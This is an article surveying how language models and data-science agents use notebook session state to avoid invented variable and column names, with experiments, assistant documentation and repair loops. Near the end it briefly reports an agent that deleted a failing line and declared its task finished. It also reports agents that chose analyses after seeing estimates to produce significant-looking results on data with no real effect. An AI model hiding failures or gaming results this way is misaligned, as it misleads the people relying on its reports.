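A column list taken from a file goes out of date as the analyst works. Software connected to the kernel can describe the session's current variables at any moment, but Yin and colleagues left open whether such a description would work better. Researchers have since given models the kernel's contents in two experiments. Scores hardly changed in one, and accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points in the other. The models did not write code from an analyst's request in either experiment, so both are indirect evidence about invented names.

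### Every variable in its printed form

In *Themisto*, Grotov and Titov (2025) used recordings from an earlier project that had logged 20 participants working on two data-science tasks, with more than 9,000 cell executions in 29 notebooks. They reran four of these notebooks in the recorded order, 1,453 executions in all, and saved the contents of the kernel at each step. The recordings include the debugging steps that a finished notebook leaves out.

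Five models were tested on 200 sampled examples. They had to predict the next cell that the analyst ran and, in a separate task, what a given cell would print. Every prompt contained the earlier cells and their outputs. In the second condition, the prompt also listed the kernel's variables, each with its name, size in bytes and printed form, the text that Python displays for it.

| Exact matches | Output, without variables | Output, with variables | Next cell, without variables | Next cell, with variables |
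|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 16% | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 16% | 15% | 6% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 18% | 9% | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 17% | 16% | 12% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 18% | 19% | 13% | 14% |

With 200 examples, one percentage point is two answers, so nearly all these differences are too small to mean anything. The exception is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose exact matches on output prediction fell by half.

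That fall may have more to do with formatting than with understanding. Grotov and Titov also scored how similar each answer was to the correct text. Claude's score fell only from 0.38 to 0.34 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap between words in the same order, and from 0.50 to 0.48 on ChrF, which compares short runs of characters. Its answers were therefore almost as similar to the correct text as before, though far fewer matched it exactly. Exact matching is sensitive to stray characters. Before the researchers stripped language labels and extra spaces from the answers, Claude matched 1% of next cells instead of 12%, and GPT-4o matched none.

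The models may also have received few column names. In an example from the paper's appendix, the analyst splits a column called `info` into separate actions, producing a table of about two million rows and three columns. The kernel entry for the dataframe gives its size, 75,310,105 bytes, and a printed form that stops after the first column name, `user_id`. Two text variables in the same example stop after exactly 15 characters, which suggests software cut every value to a fixed length. Grotov and Titov may have shortened the values only for publication. But if the models also saw the shortened values, the added session state gave them only one of the three column names, while the code in the prompt already mentioned the other two.

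A longer limit would not entirely solve the problem, because pandas also shortens what it prints. When the analyst displayed this table, pandas replaced the middle column with dots.

The scoring also makes it hard to learn anything about names. In one example, the analyst ran `target.value_counts()` and then `target.value_counts(normalize=True)`. Predicting `target.head()` for the second cell would have used the right variable but failed to match. A prediction of `df.value_counts(normalize=True)` would have scored well on similarity, even if the session had no `df` and the code would crash. Nobody ran the predicted cells, so the experiment can't show whether including the kernel's contents in the prompt reduced the number of invented names.

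Grotov and Titov conclude that adding all the available information does not help and that the information should be selected carefully. They also warn against drawing general conclusions from two tasks and a few notebooks.

### A summary of the variables that a cell uses

Wang, Hernández López and colleagues (2026) tested a more selective method in *Runtime-Augmented LLMs for Crash Detection and Diagnosis in ML Notebooks*. Before the analyst runs a cell, their system, CRANE-LLM, predicts whether it will crash. The system parses the cell to find the variables, functions and attributes the code mentions, then looks them up in the kernel and summarises them. For a dataframe, the summary gives each column's kind of value, its range or number of different values, and a few examples. For other arrays, it gives the shape, the data type and whether any values are missing.

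The model receives this summary with the cell and all the code that has already run, in execution order. The researchers instructed it to reply with a short explanation and a verdict, and to predict a crash only if it was certain. They asked each question five times and took the majority answer.

The same four researchers had built the test set. Wang, Nilsson and colleagues (2025), in *JunoBench*, reproduced 111 crashes from public Kaggle notebooks and wrote a minimal fix for each, which makes 222 notebooks, half of which crash. The researchers report both accuracy and F1. If *P* is the share of predicted crashes that are real and *R* is the share of real crashes that the model predicts, then

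F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

On this test set, a model that always predicted a crash would have an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 67%.

With the kernel summary, accuracy in detecting and diagnosing crashes rose by 7–10 percentage points and F1 by 8–11 points across three models. The gains were larger when the model also had to explain the crash correctly. The counts of crashes that each model detected show part of the improvement:

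| Crashes detected, out of 111 | Code only | Code and kernel summary |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 90 | 99 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 79 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (2024) | 71 | 74 |

Qwen's accuracy rose by 7 points, or about 15 notebooks, but it detected only three more crashes. Most of the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms or better explanations.

One of the crashes shows how the summary helps. A notebook loads a table from a file and tries to draw a violin plot, which shows how numbers are distributed, from the `species` column. The column exists, but it holds text. Gemini and Qwen did not predict the crash when they had only the code. Both predicted it when they had a summary that described `species` as a category with three values, and both explained that the plot needs a numeric column.

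The name in this example was correct, as it was in much of the benchmark. The researchers attribute 45 of the 111 crashes to misused library functions, 25 to confusion about the data, 20 to cells run out of order and 18 to faulty logic. Only 10 crashes involved an undefined variable. The benchmark also excludes crashes from incompatible library versions, and people appear to have written most or all of the code. The 7–10 points therefore measure how well a model judges existing code, not whether it invents fewer names.

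### Pandas tables and cells run out of order

The benefit varied by library, cause of the crash and model. Comparisons between libraries are rough because each of the five main ones, including pandas, has only 30 notebooks (15 that crash and their 15 fixed versions), so a single notebook changes a library's accuracy by 3.3 points.

For pandas code, a kernel summary can supply information that isn't in any executed cell, such as the columns and types of a table loaded from a file. But CRANE-LLM describes only the first 20 columns by default. If the prompt doesn't make clear that the list is incomplete, a model given 20 columns of a 50-column table may treat a real column as nonexistent.

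The out-of-order crashes are different because they are often detectable from the code alone. All 10 undefined variables belong to this group, and each was defined in a cell that had not run. Since the prompt lists only the cells that did run, a careful reader can see that the definition is missing. The group also includes a cell that deletes a column and crashes when rerun. If the bicycle notebook had already run `trips = trips.drop(columns="end_stn")`, for example, running it again would raise a `KeyError`, and the model could predict this from the executed cells without seeing the table.

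An assistant that reads the saved notebook from top to bottom would probably gain more from a live summary than these models did, because it lacks this record of what ran and when. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that execution order is information about the session, so their comparison may understate the benefit.

Accurate information about the session can also mislead a model that is wrong about a library. In one repaired notebook, the code rescales a table with scikit-learn's `StandardScaler`. The summary showed that the table had missing values, and all three models predicted a crash, although `StandardScaler` ignores missing values. Without the summary, none of the models made this mistake, because nothing in the code revealed the missing values. Adding the function's documentation corrected GPT-5 but not the other two. Across the benchmark, documentation did not improve crash detection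 for any model and lengthened the prompts by an average of 73.6%.

The researchers also removed one kind of information at a time. Qwen did worse whichever kind they removed, and worst without shapes or types. GPT-5 depended most on information about values. One notebook crashed because the images had one colour channel and the neural network expected three. Without the summary of shapes, Qwen failed to predict the crash, but GPT-5 and Gemini still predicted it, apparently from the setting `color_mode="grayscale"` in more than 200 lines of earlier code. A stronger model can recover such facts when the code contains them. None of these tests removed column names separately.

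### Why the results differ

The experiments started from different prompts. In Grotov and Titov's test, the models could already read the earlier outputs, including any tables the analyst had displayed, so information from the kernel added less. The comparison prompt for CRANE-LLM contained executed code, apparently without outputs. JunoBench's notebooks were also tidier than the recorded sessions, which included the clutter of ordinary work, because the researchers ran only the cells needed to reproduce each crash.

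The task probably explains most of the flat scores for next-cell prediction. Those models had no request to follow, so they had to guess what the analyst would do next, and a complete list of variables barely narrows that down. A cell's output, however, follows from the code and the data, so the kernel state should have helped models predict it. The shortened printed forms are a likelier reason that it didn't.

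The age of the models explains less of the difference in results, because Qwen2.5-Coder-32B dates from 2024, like the models in Grotov and Titov's test, and still benefited from CRANE-LLM's summaries.

Research on program repair gives some support to the idea that it matters which information goes into the prompt and how it is formatted. In *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (both 2023) a faulty program, a failing test and a trace, which is a log of each line that ran and each change to a variable. Adding the trace improved results in only two of six combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4's share of correct fixes fell from 79.1% to 73.7% on students' Python programs and rose from 49.3% to 51.1% on Java programs.

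Some traces had more than 10,000 entries, and the researchers cut any prompt longer than 200 lines, so the prompt sometimes left out part of the log. In two of the three datasets, failed repairs tended to have longer traces, although harder bugs may produce longer logs. Having GPT-4 condense the trace first gave the highest or second-highest share of correct fixes among the methods compared in all six combinations. *Do Code Semantics Help?* (2025) likewise found that traces were of limited use, both for training code models and for improving their answers afterwards.

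A trace records a program's history and a kernel summary records its current state, so the two are only loosely comparable. Still, Haque and colleagues compared raw and condensed information on the same task, which neither notebook experiment did. Researchers could test this comparison directly in notebooks by giving ARCADE's requests to a current model with three prompts (earlier cells alone, cells with raw printed variables, and cells with a summary) and running the resulting code.

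### Choosing variables before the code exists

CRANE-LLM can select the relevant variables because the cell already exists. An assistant that is about to write the cell must select them from the request alone. In "Show the ten stations where the typical ride lasts longest", the word "ride" points to `ride_min` in `trips`, but nothing points to `by_stn`, the table that already holds the medians.

Software could ask the model for a draft and look up its variables in the kernel, much as Jain and colleagues used a draft call to search for documentation. This can correct invented columns but not invented variables. If the draft contains `trips["duration"]`, the lookup finds `trips` and returns its real columns. If the draft contains `df["duration"]` and the kernel has no `df`, the lookup returns nothing, and the model still has no way to learn that the table is named `trips`.

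Sending a short entry for every variable avoids this problem. *Plainbook* (de Alfaro, Aubert and colleagues, 2026) describes a notebook in which the user writes plain-language descriptions and a model writes the code. Each prompt contains the description of the new cell, the descriptions and code of all earlier cells, and a list of the current variables with their types. For a pandas dataframe, the list also gives column names and types. The user can also include the previous cell's output.

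Plainbook also keeps the column list current. It saves the kernel's state after each cell and always runs cells from top to bottom. If the user changes a cell's description, Plainbook marks the code in that cell and all later cells as out of date. Before it regenerates a cell's code, it makes sure that the cells above have run, so the column list matches the tables the new code will use. This would have prevented the outdated `dur` in the bicycle preview. However, the analyst can't run cells out of order.

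The system leaves out the variables' values to protect confidential data and reduce cost. De Alfaro and colleagues say the earlier code seems to be enough in practice, but they base this on using the system for a university committee's data analysis, not on a controlled comparison. CoCoNote's smoker column is a reason for caution, because a model without the values used the wrong label.

Some of what the model needs isn't in the kernel. *IntentLint* (Feng, Zhao and Crisan, 2026) describes software that infers a team's goals and assumptions from a shared notebook and turns them into rules the analysts can edit. It then checks each new request against the rules before a model writes any code. A rule that "ride length" means `ride_min` could prevent the silent error of using `billed_min` instead, which a list of valid columns would not. Feng and colleagues tested the software with 16 analysts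 and found that it made them more aware of their colleagues' intentions, but did not report whether it reduced coding errors.

### A summary of the bicycle session

Suppose `trips.csv` has 12,480 rides and 64 stations. After the three cells have run, a compact summary of the kernel might be:

```text
pandas 2.2.3
trips: DataFrame, 12,480 rows
  start_stn: text, 64 values, e.g. Canal St, Mill Ln
  end_stn: text, 64 values, e.g. Mill Ln, Canal St
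  ride_min: integer, 1 to 312
  billed_min: integer, 30 to 330
by_stn: DataFrame, 64 rows, row labels start_stn
  med_min: decimal, 6.0 to 41.5
  count: integer, 12 to 803
```

The summary lists `ride_min`, while the saved preview still shows the old name, `dur`. The summary also includes `by_stn`, whose columns aren't in any file, and shows that `start_stn` is now a row label in `by_stn`. The first line rules out `trips.append`, which pandas 2 removed.

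Entries for variables and columns suit the way analysts work. Freund and colleagues represent a notebook's state at the same two levels, because cells pass data to each other through variables and analysts often change one column at a time. Their model also allows two variables to refer to the same dataframe. After `rides = trips`, a column added through `rides` also appears in `trips`, so a good summary would list the table once under both names.

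The cost of pasting a table grows with its number of rows. If a table has *n* rows and *c* columns, and each entry takes *v* tokens including the comma, the cost is about *n* × *c* × *v*. With about 2.5 tokens per entry, `trips` comes to 12,480 × 4 × 2.5, or roughly 125,000 tokens. A summary costs about *c* × *s*, where *s* is the number of tokens per column, however many rows there are. These are rough estimates, since models divide text into tokens differently:

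| What the prompt contains | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|
| All of `trips`, as comma-separated text | 125,000 |
| First five rows of `trips` | 70 |
| Column names and types for both tables | 60 |
| The summary above | 130 |

The summary uses about a thousandth as many tokens as the full table, but about twice as many as a five-row preview. The difference between the three short versions hardly matters for a session this small, but it would for a table with 1,000 columns, which would need about 16,000 tokens at 16 per column.

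For the request about the ten stations, names and types would be enough. The model should still receive the earlier cells, because the summary does not record whether `med_min` came from `ride_min` or `billed_min`. The sample values help when a request mentions a particular station, but they show only two of the 64. Software would have to search the column itself to find how the others are spelled in the file.

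## Assistants and agents that can look up the session

Before assistants moved into notebooks, analysts had to collect the session context by hand and paste it into a chat window. In 2023, Chopra, Singha and colleagues watched 14 professional data scientists at a large technology company do this (*Challenges in Using Conversational AI for Data Science*, 2025). The participants worked in a notebook of their choice and used ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5 models, in a browser.

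In the study described in the preprint *Conversational Challenges in AI-Powered Data Science* (2023), each participant had an hour for four tasks on records of emergency medical calls in New York. They had to convert a text column to dates, split a column at its semicolons, choose columns that would help predict response times, and draw a heatmap. The researchers kept ChatGPT outside the notebook to see which context people chose to include in their prompts.

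### What people leave out of a prompt

The participants wrote 111 prompts and spent 64% of their time preparing them. Nearly 45% of the prompts included some of the data. To get a few rows or the column names, participants ran `df.head()`, `df.columns` or `df.dtypes` and copied the output into the browser. Three opened the file in Excel because selecting cells was easier there.

All 14 participants had to correct something ChatGPT had assumed about their data. It often guessed a column's type from its name. One participant noticed that it had treated the type of call, a category, as an integer. Wrong guesses about types crashed two participants' model-training code and gave three others meaningless charts, such as scatter plots of yes-or-no columns. The column names in these cases could all have been right, as with the smoker column in CoCoNote.

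The column to be split usually had three parts, as in "Brooklyn; K7; 11211", but some rows had no postcode. ChatGPT wrote code for three parts. Participants seldom noticed the shorter rows themselves, so they couldn't mention them in the prompt. Chopra and colleagues report that the code crashed with an `IndexError`. (The code they print uses pandas' `.str[2]`, which returns a missing value for a short row, so the crash probably came from a version with ordinary Python lists.)

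Leaving out the library also changed the answer. Three participants who didn't mention pandas or a dataframe got functions from Python's standard library, such as `strptime()` instead of `to_datetime()`. Both functions exist, but `strptime()` converts a single piece of text, while `to_datetime()` converts a whole column.

ChatGPT also tended to repeat the line that loads the file. Some participants ran it by accident, overwrote their dataframes and had to rerun the notebook from the top. In the bicycle session, running that line again would bring back the old column name, `dur`.

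In the accompanying survey, 98 data scientists had used a language model for their work. Of these, 86% agreed that including data context improves the responses, and 59% found it tedious to work out which context was relevant. The researchers did not count invented names, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the study is better evidence of what people leave out of their prompts, which depends less on the model's age.

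### What notebook assistants send to the model

An assistant inside the notebook can collect some of this context automatically. The table compares official documentation for two companies' products. Genie Code is the newer of the two Databricks assistants.

| Context | Databricks Assistant (July 2025) | Databricks Genie Code (June 2026) | JetBrains AI Assistant (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
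| Cells | Current cell | Current cell and any the user attaches | One cell or the whole notebook, when the user asks for an explanation |
| Outputs | Error trace, when the user asks for a diagnosis | Error trace, attached cells' outputs, charts | A displayed table, when the user selects an action beside it |
| Live variables | Not listed | Not listed | Dataframes that the user mentions |
| Column names | Known for catalogued tables, sometimes guessed for dataframes | Known for catalogued tables, sometimes guessed for dataframes | Not specified |
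| Sample rows | Not used | Not listed | Not specified |

For dataframes, Databricks' *Tips to improve Genie Code responses* advises users to supply a starting query so that the assistant can get the column names "and not have to guess". Tables in Unity Catalog, the company's register of data, don't have this problem because Genie Code receives their column names and descriptions automatically.

If `trips` came from a catalogued table, Genie Code would have access to its original columns. But the catalogue would still list `dur` after the second cell renamed that column in the notebook, and it would not contain `by_stn`.

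The list of context that Genie Code receives automatically includes the current cell and the user's earlier questions, but not the notebook's earlier cells. The list may be incomplete, since according to the same page Genie Code can also see charts in the notebook. In ARCADE, leaving out earlier cells lowered scores far more than leaving out the column description. A user can attach a cell by typing `@cell`, but has to know which one matters.

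Databricks appears to have changed its policy on data values. In July 2025, it stated that its assistant did not use row-level data. The 2026 page no longer includes that statement, although it still suggests adding a sample value to a column's description, such as "6-2" for a height in feet and inches. An attached output can also contain values, so anyone who chose the product because of the older policy has reason to check the current one.

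JetBrains' *AI Assistant in Jupyter notebooks* mostly explains how to use the assistant, with less detail on what data it sends. Users can mention a dataframe by typing `#`, ask for a chart of it, or have the assistant fix a cell that failed. For suggested prompts, the page refers to "notebook data sent for analysis" without listing the data. It doesn't specify whether the model receives a mentioned dataframe as column names, a preview or a full table.

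Completion tools, which suggest code as the analyst types, may receive even less context. If a tool receives only the code, it can suggest a column that doesn't exist even while the real table is displayed directly below the cell.

### From receiving context to looking it up

An agent, which can run code and read the result before it continues, doesn't depend on someone else to choose the context. Connected to the kernel of the bicycle session, it could answer the request about the ten stations in three calls:

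```python
# first call: lists by_stn and trips
%whos DataFrame

# second call
print(trips.columns.tolist(), by_stn.columns.tolist())
# ['start_stn', 'end_stn', 'ride_min', 'billed_min'] ['med_min', 'count']

# third call
by_stn.sort_values("med_min", ascending=False).head(10)
```

Because the first call lists every dataframe, it reveals `by_stn` even if the agent would have guessed `df`.

Many agents run code in their own process, with access to the project's files but not to the analyst's kernel. Such an agent can open `trips.csv` and read its header, where it will find `dur` but not `by_stn`. The name `dur` is right in a complete script that loads the file again, but it causes a `KeyError` in a cell written for the open notebook. An agent that checks the data can therefore still get a name wrong, because it checked a different copy from the one in the notebook.

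### How often agents look before they write

The best recent count comes from *Inference After Coding Agents*, a statistics paper by Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026). They gave GPT-6-Luna data on 410 fast-food restaurants from a well-known minimum-wage study and asked it to estimate the effect on employment and report the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. They restarted the agent about 3,000 times, each time on a random sample of 150 restaurants, and had other GPT-6-Luna agents label what it was doing at every step.

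Agents can inspect the data, unlike a model that must complete `df['` from a ten-word request. In 2,944 labelled runs, 94% of the agents did so within the first tenth of their steps, for example by reading the list of variables or counting missing values. The other 6% spent that time setting up their software. Of all the agents, 97.9% ran some analysis before saving any code to a file.

The figure may not apply to other tasks, because the prompt partly encouraged the agents to inspect the data. Other recent systems require inspection. The instructions in *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis* (2026) tell the agent to examine the database's schema and sample rows first, and warn that reading notes from earlier projects does not count. *GRACE* (2026) describes agents that are given the column list in the prompt and told to use only those columns. High rates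 of inspection in such systems partly measure how well the agents follow instructions.

Agents can follow the opposite instruction just as closely. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) studied AIDE and ML-Master, two systems that build prediction models from tables, both running on GPT-5-mini (2025). The systems' prompts told the model to avoid exploratory analysis, and in ordinary runs it never did any. The model may still have had the column names, because exploratory analysis involves much more than listing columns.

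The researchers also put the results of a deliberately misleading analysis into the prompt to see whether the agents would use them. AIDE mentioned the analysis in 21% of cases, and the analysis affected its choice of columns in 5%. Ignoring the analysis was harmless because it was wrong, but the agents would probably have given a correct one little more attention. An agent may therefore ignore information about the data when it writes code, even if that information is in the prompt.

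Nobody appears to have run the same agent with and without an inspection step and counted the invented names. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) offers an indirect comparison, examining agents that build financial models in spreadsheets with all the input data written out in the prompt. At least 8.7% of the 23,186 tool calls returned an error. The most common Python error was `NameError`, with 291 cases, and `KeyError` came fourth, with 95.

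In BankerToolBench, another test of financial work, `KeyError` and `TypeError` together made up nearly half of the failures in shell commands. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* attributes the difference to the prompts. Agents that already have all the inputs as text don't have to look anything up under a key that might be wrong. That explanation is plausible, but the two benchmarks also have different tasks.

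Unlike the undefined `df` from a model without context, most of the `NameError` cases came from agents writing long scripts in pieces, where a later piece used a name that an earlier one was supposed to define. Inspecting the input data wouldn't have helped, because the agents had lost track of their own variables.

Looking at the data first can also bias the results. Gunsilius and colleagues found that GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis in 12.6% of runs when the sample made the result look at least as strong, and in 7.2% when it did not. On simulated data without real effects, four recent agents reported a statistically significant result in 54–98% of runs when asked for a compelling finding. The bias comes from trying several analyses and choosing among them after seeing the estimates. Printing the column names does not cause it, because the names contain no information about the results.

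### Repair after an error

An agent that guesses wrong can read the error message and try again. Several teams built this loop into their systems for SemEval-2025 Task 8, a competition in answering questions about tables. The test had 522 questions about 15 tables, and many teams had a model write pandas code to find each answer.

Site, Erdemir and Eryiğit (2025), in *ITUNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 8*, counted code failures before and after repair. Their prompt listed every column with its type, up to five sample values and its number of distinct values. When code failed, they sent it back to the model with the error message. The competition system allowed one repair, and they tried a second in a separate analysis.

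| Model | Failed at first | After one repair | After two repairs | Correct answers, one repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 15 | 7 | 5 | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 18 | 9 | 5 | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (2024) | 25 | 8 | 5 | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 16 | 10 | 9 | 83.1% |

The first repair fixed between 38% and 68% of the failures, and the second fixed only a few more. The totals combine `KeyError` with other runtime errors, and for the DeepSeek models they also include syntax errors and answers that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. They are therefore an upper limit on invented names, and they are low because the models already had the column list.

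Because few answers failed to run, repair could also add little to accuracy. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the first repair made 17 more answers run. Even if all 17 were correct, the score would have risen by only 3.3 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B could have gained at most 1.1 points. Assuming the counts and scores come from the same runs, each model still had between 80 and 88 wrong answers after the repair, and about nine in ten of them came from code that ran.

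In *LyS at SemEval 2025 Task 8*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2025) also used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. When they added a repair step and more detailed column information together, accuracy on the full tables rose from 77.5% to 85.0% on the 320 development questions. They credit the error feedback, but in Site and colleagues' system, the same model's code failed to run on only 11 of the development questions (3.4%). If the code in Gude and colleagues' system crashed about as often, repair could explain less than half of the 7.5-point gain, and the column information probably contributed the rest.

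The two additions raised accuracy by only about one point on small samples of the same tables, with at most 20 rows each. In the competition, the system scored 65% on the full tables. The researchers attribute the fall to more complicated data, such as cells containing lists without brackets.

### Which errors persist

Some wrong names are easier to repair than others. *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility* (2026) describes an attempt to get old, human-written notebooks running again. At the start, `NameError` was the most common error, with 51,772 cases, followed by `AttributeError` with 19,923. `KeyError` had 2,773. The two models that made the repairs, one of them GPT-5.2 (2025), removed most of the `NameError` and `KeyError` cases early. `AttributeError` was then the most common remaining error.

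One reason may be that the correct names are in different places. A missing variable is often defined in another cell, and a missing column is in a table the model can print. The replacement for a removed library function is in neither place, so the model needs documentation or correct knowledge of the installed version.

Agents show the same difficulty with libraries. *DSAEval* (2026) describes data-science agents that called nonexistent or outdated functions, failed repeatedly and never reached the modelling stage. *AgenticDataBench* (2026) has a separate category for agents that can't correct their own errors. The coding agent Codex, running on the Qwen3.5 model, often failed this way after passing invalid function arguments or making small mistakes in shell commands. Giving agents more time and steps overall only prolonged these unproductive loops.

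An agent that explores several solutions in parallel can also repeat an error it has already fixed in one of them. AIDE passed the error message from a crash only to the attempt created to fix that crash. Au and colleagues found that 46% of the programs AIDE wrote hit a bug that had already appeared in the same run. One common bug was passing `verbose_eval`, a parameter that the installed version of the LightGBM library no longer accepted.

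They added a shared record of failed calls and working replacements to the prompt before each new program. Repeated bugs fell to 7.8%, and the share of programs that ran rose from 54.7% to 79.0%. The number of AIDE runs that produced no valid result fell from 17 of 90 to zero. The model was the same throughout, so the gain came from including information from earlier attempts about the installed software.

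### Why a wrong existing column survives

The repair loop starts only when Python reports an error, so it catches `trips["duration"]` but not a ranking by `billed_min`.

Repair can even increase the number of silent errors. Let *e* be the share of answers that crash at first, *f* the share of those crashes that repair turns into running code, and *g* the share of the repaired answers that are right. Then

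additional right answers = *e* × *f* × *g*, and additional silent errors = *e* × *f* × (1 − *g*).

The repair loop doesn't remove existing silent errors, because answers that run never enter it. In the repair experiment by Miranda-Pena and colleagues, for example, the share of GPT-4's DS-1000 answers that ran but were wrong rose from 29.1% to 36.0%.

In the bicycle session, for example, an agent prints the columns of `trips` after the `KeyError` for `duration` and finds both `ride_min` and `billed_min`. It no longer has to invent a name, but it has to choose between two real ones, and the code will run even if it chooses the wrong one. In the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, agents made this kind of mistake when they looked for a book's language in the `description` column when it was in `details`.

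An agent can also remove an error without fixing its cause. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* cites an example from BankerToolBench in which an agent deleted the failing line and declared the task finished. In the paper's own runs, agents usually corrected the line. Of the 547 runs with at least one visible Python failure, 539 still delivered a workbook, though a delivered workbook can contain wrong figures.

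Retrying after errors can miss wrong values just as it can miss wrong columns. *MRT at SemEval-2025 Task 8* (Hormazábal Lagos, Bueno Sáez and colleagues, 2025) allowed up to three retries after an error. In a system based on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 (2024), about 14% of the remaining mistakes came from filtering for the wrong value, such as searching for "Biden" in a column that contained "Joe Biden". The prompt listed only the most frequent values of such columns, and an empty result did not trigger a retry.

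Code can turn some of these silent errors into visible ones. The instructions in *GRACE* ask agents to add assertions, which are lines that stop the program if a stated condition is false:

```python
rides = trips[trips["start_stn"] == "Canal Street"]
assert len(rides) > 0, "no ride starts at Canal Street"
```

The file has "Canal St", so the second line raises an error and gives the agent a reason to look at the column's values. But checking that the result isn't empty would not catch the mistaken use of `billed_min`, because that column has a value for every ride. The agent would need to know that billed minutes are rounded, and if it knew that, it would probably have chosen `ride_min`.

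In newer agents, many of the remaining failures concern which columns and rows to return, rather than finding the right input column. *DataSpace* (2026) classifies 136 failures by Grok 4.5, the strongest model in its controlled comparison. In 60 of them, the agent had computed what it needed but then added or left out columns in the final answer. In another 17, it misunderstood which columns or rows the user wanted. Together, these make up 57% of the failures, and they resemble the misnamed output columns in Harikumar's test of GPT-4.1.

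### Checking an action before it runs

Software can also check the names an agent uses before its code runs. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does this for software-engineering agents, which fix faults in existing programs rather than analyse data. Shan, Huo and colleagues first examined 4,398 runs of one such agent, SWE-agent. About 8% of its 120,801 actions were based on a false assumption about the project or its tools, such as that a missing file or function existed. These actions occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones.

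Recovering from one of these mistakes typically took the agent three steps and about 22,400 tokens. In 30.3% of the cases the researchers traced, the agent never retried the action correctly.

StateMirror identifies the assumptions behind an agent's action and tests each one without running the action. Suppose the agent is about to run a script that contains `from dvc import DVC`. The checker infers from the code that a package called `dvc` must be available and must contain something called `DVC`. It searches the project's files, finds the package but no `DVC`, and warns the agent about the missing name.

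In the paper's notation, φ(*a*) is the set of conditions that action *a* assumes, and ψ(*p*, *s*) tests whether condition *p* holds in the current state *s*. The faulty assumptions are

*H*(*a*, *s*) = {*p* ∈ φ(*a*) : ψ(*p*, *s*) = false}.

If this set contains anything, the checker reports the action. When it can't determine whether a condition holds, it allows the action. It uses no language model and takes a median of 1.5 milliseconds per action.

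The test of StateMirror covered 2,508 actions from 1,197 runs by four agents. People had labelled 1,401 of them as containing a false assumption. StateMirror flagged 1,011 of these and raised 64 false alarms, which gives a precision of 94.0%, a recall of 72.2% and an F1 of 81.7%. Most misses occurred because it failed to extract the relevant condition from the code or command.

Three language models acting as judges did much worse, with the best, Qwen3.7 Plus (2026), reaching an F1 of 60.4%. But the judges are a weak baseline, because 56% of the benchmark's actions were faulty and flagging every action would give an F1 of about 72%.

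All 1,197 runs had failed. Shan and colleagues chose failed runs because evidence of errors is concentrated in them and because most of the published runs from three of the four agents were failures. Recall fell to 53.2% on false assumptions from successful SWE-agent runs, where more of the errors depended on objects or temporary files that exist only while the program runs, which a check of the project's files can't find.

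The high share of faulty actions could also have inflated the precision, but a live test with SWE-agent is more reassuring. StateMirror checked 3,829 actions and issued 50 warnings, and 46 of the flagged actions failed when they ran. In a second round, it blocked flagged actions and asked the agent for a replacement. The first replacement worked in 45 of 46 cases.

Blocking the actions reduced running time and token use but did not lead to more solved tasks. The researchers took 79 runs in which StateMirror had found a false assumption and replayed them from that point with blocking switched on. Running time fell by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%, but the agent, based on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8, solved 48 of the 79 tasks either way. An agent that can read error messages would often have corrected these mistakes eventually, so the early warning mainly let it correct them sooner.

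The published system has no condition for table columns. Adding one for notebooks would be simple in principle, because the kernel can test `"duration" in trips.columns` before the cell runs. Checking would be harder when a cell renames a column and then uses the new name, because the table doesn't have that name until the renaming line runs. The checker would have to track the change from the code, as the analysis of R scripts does.
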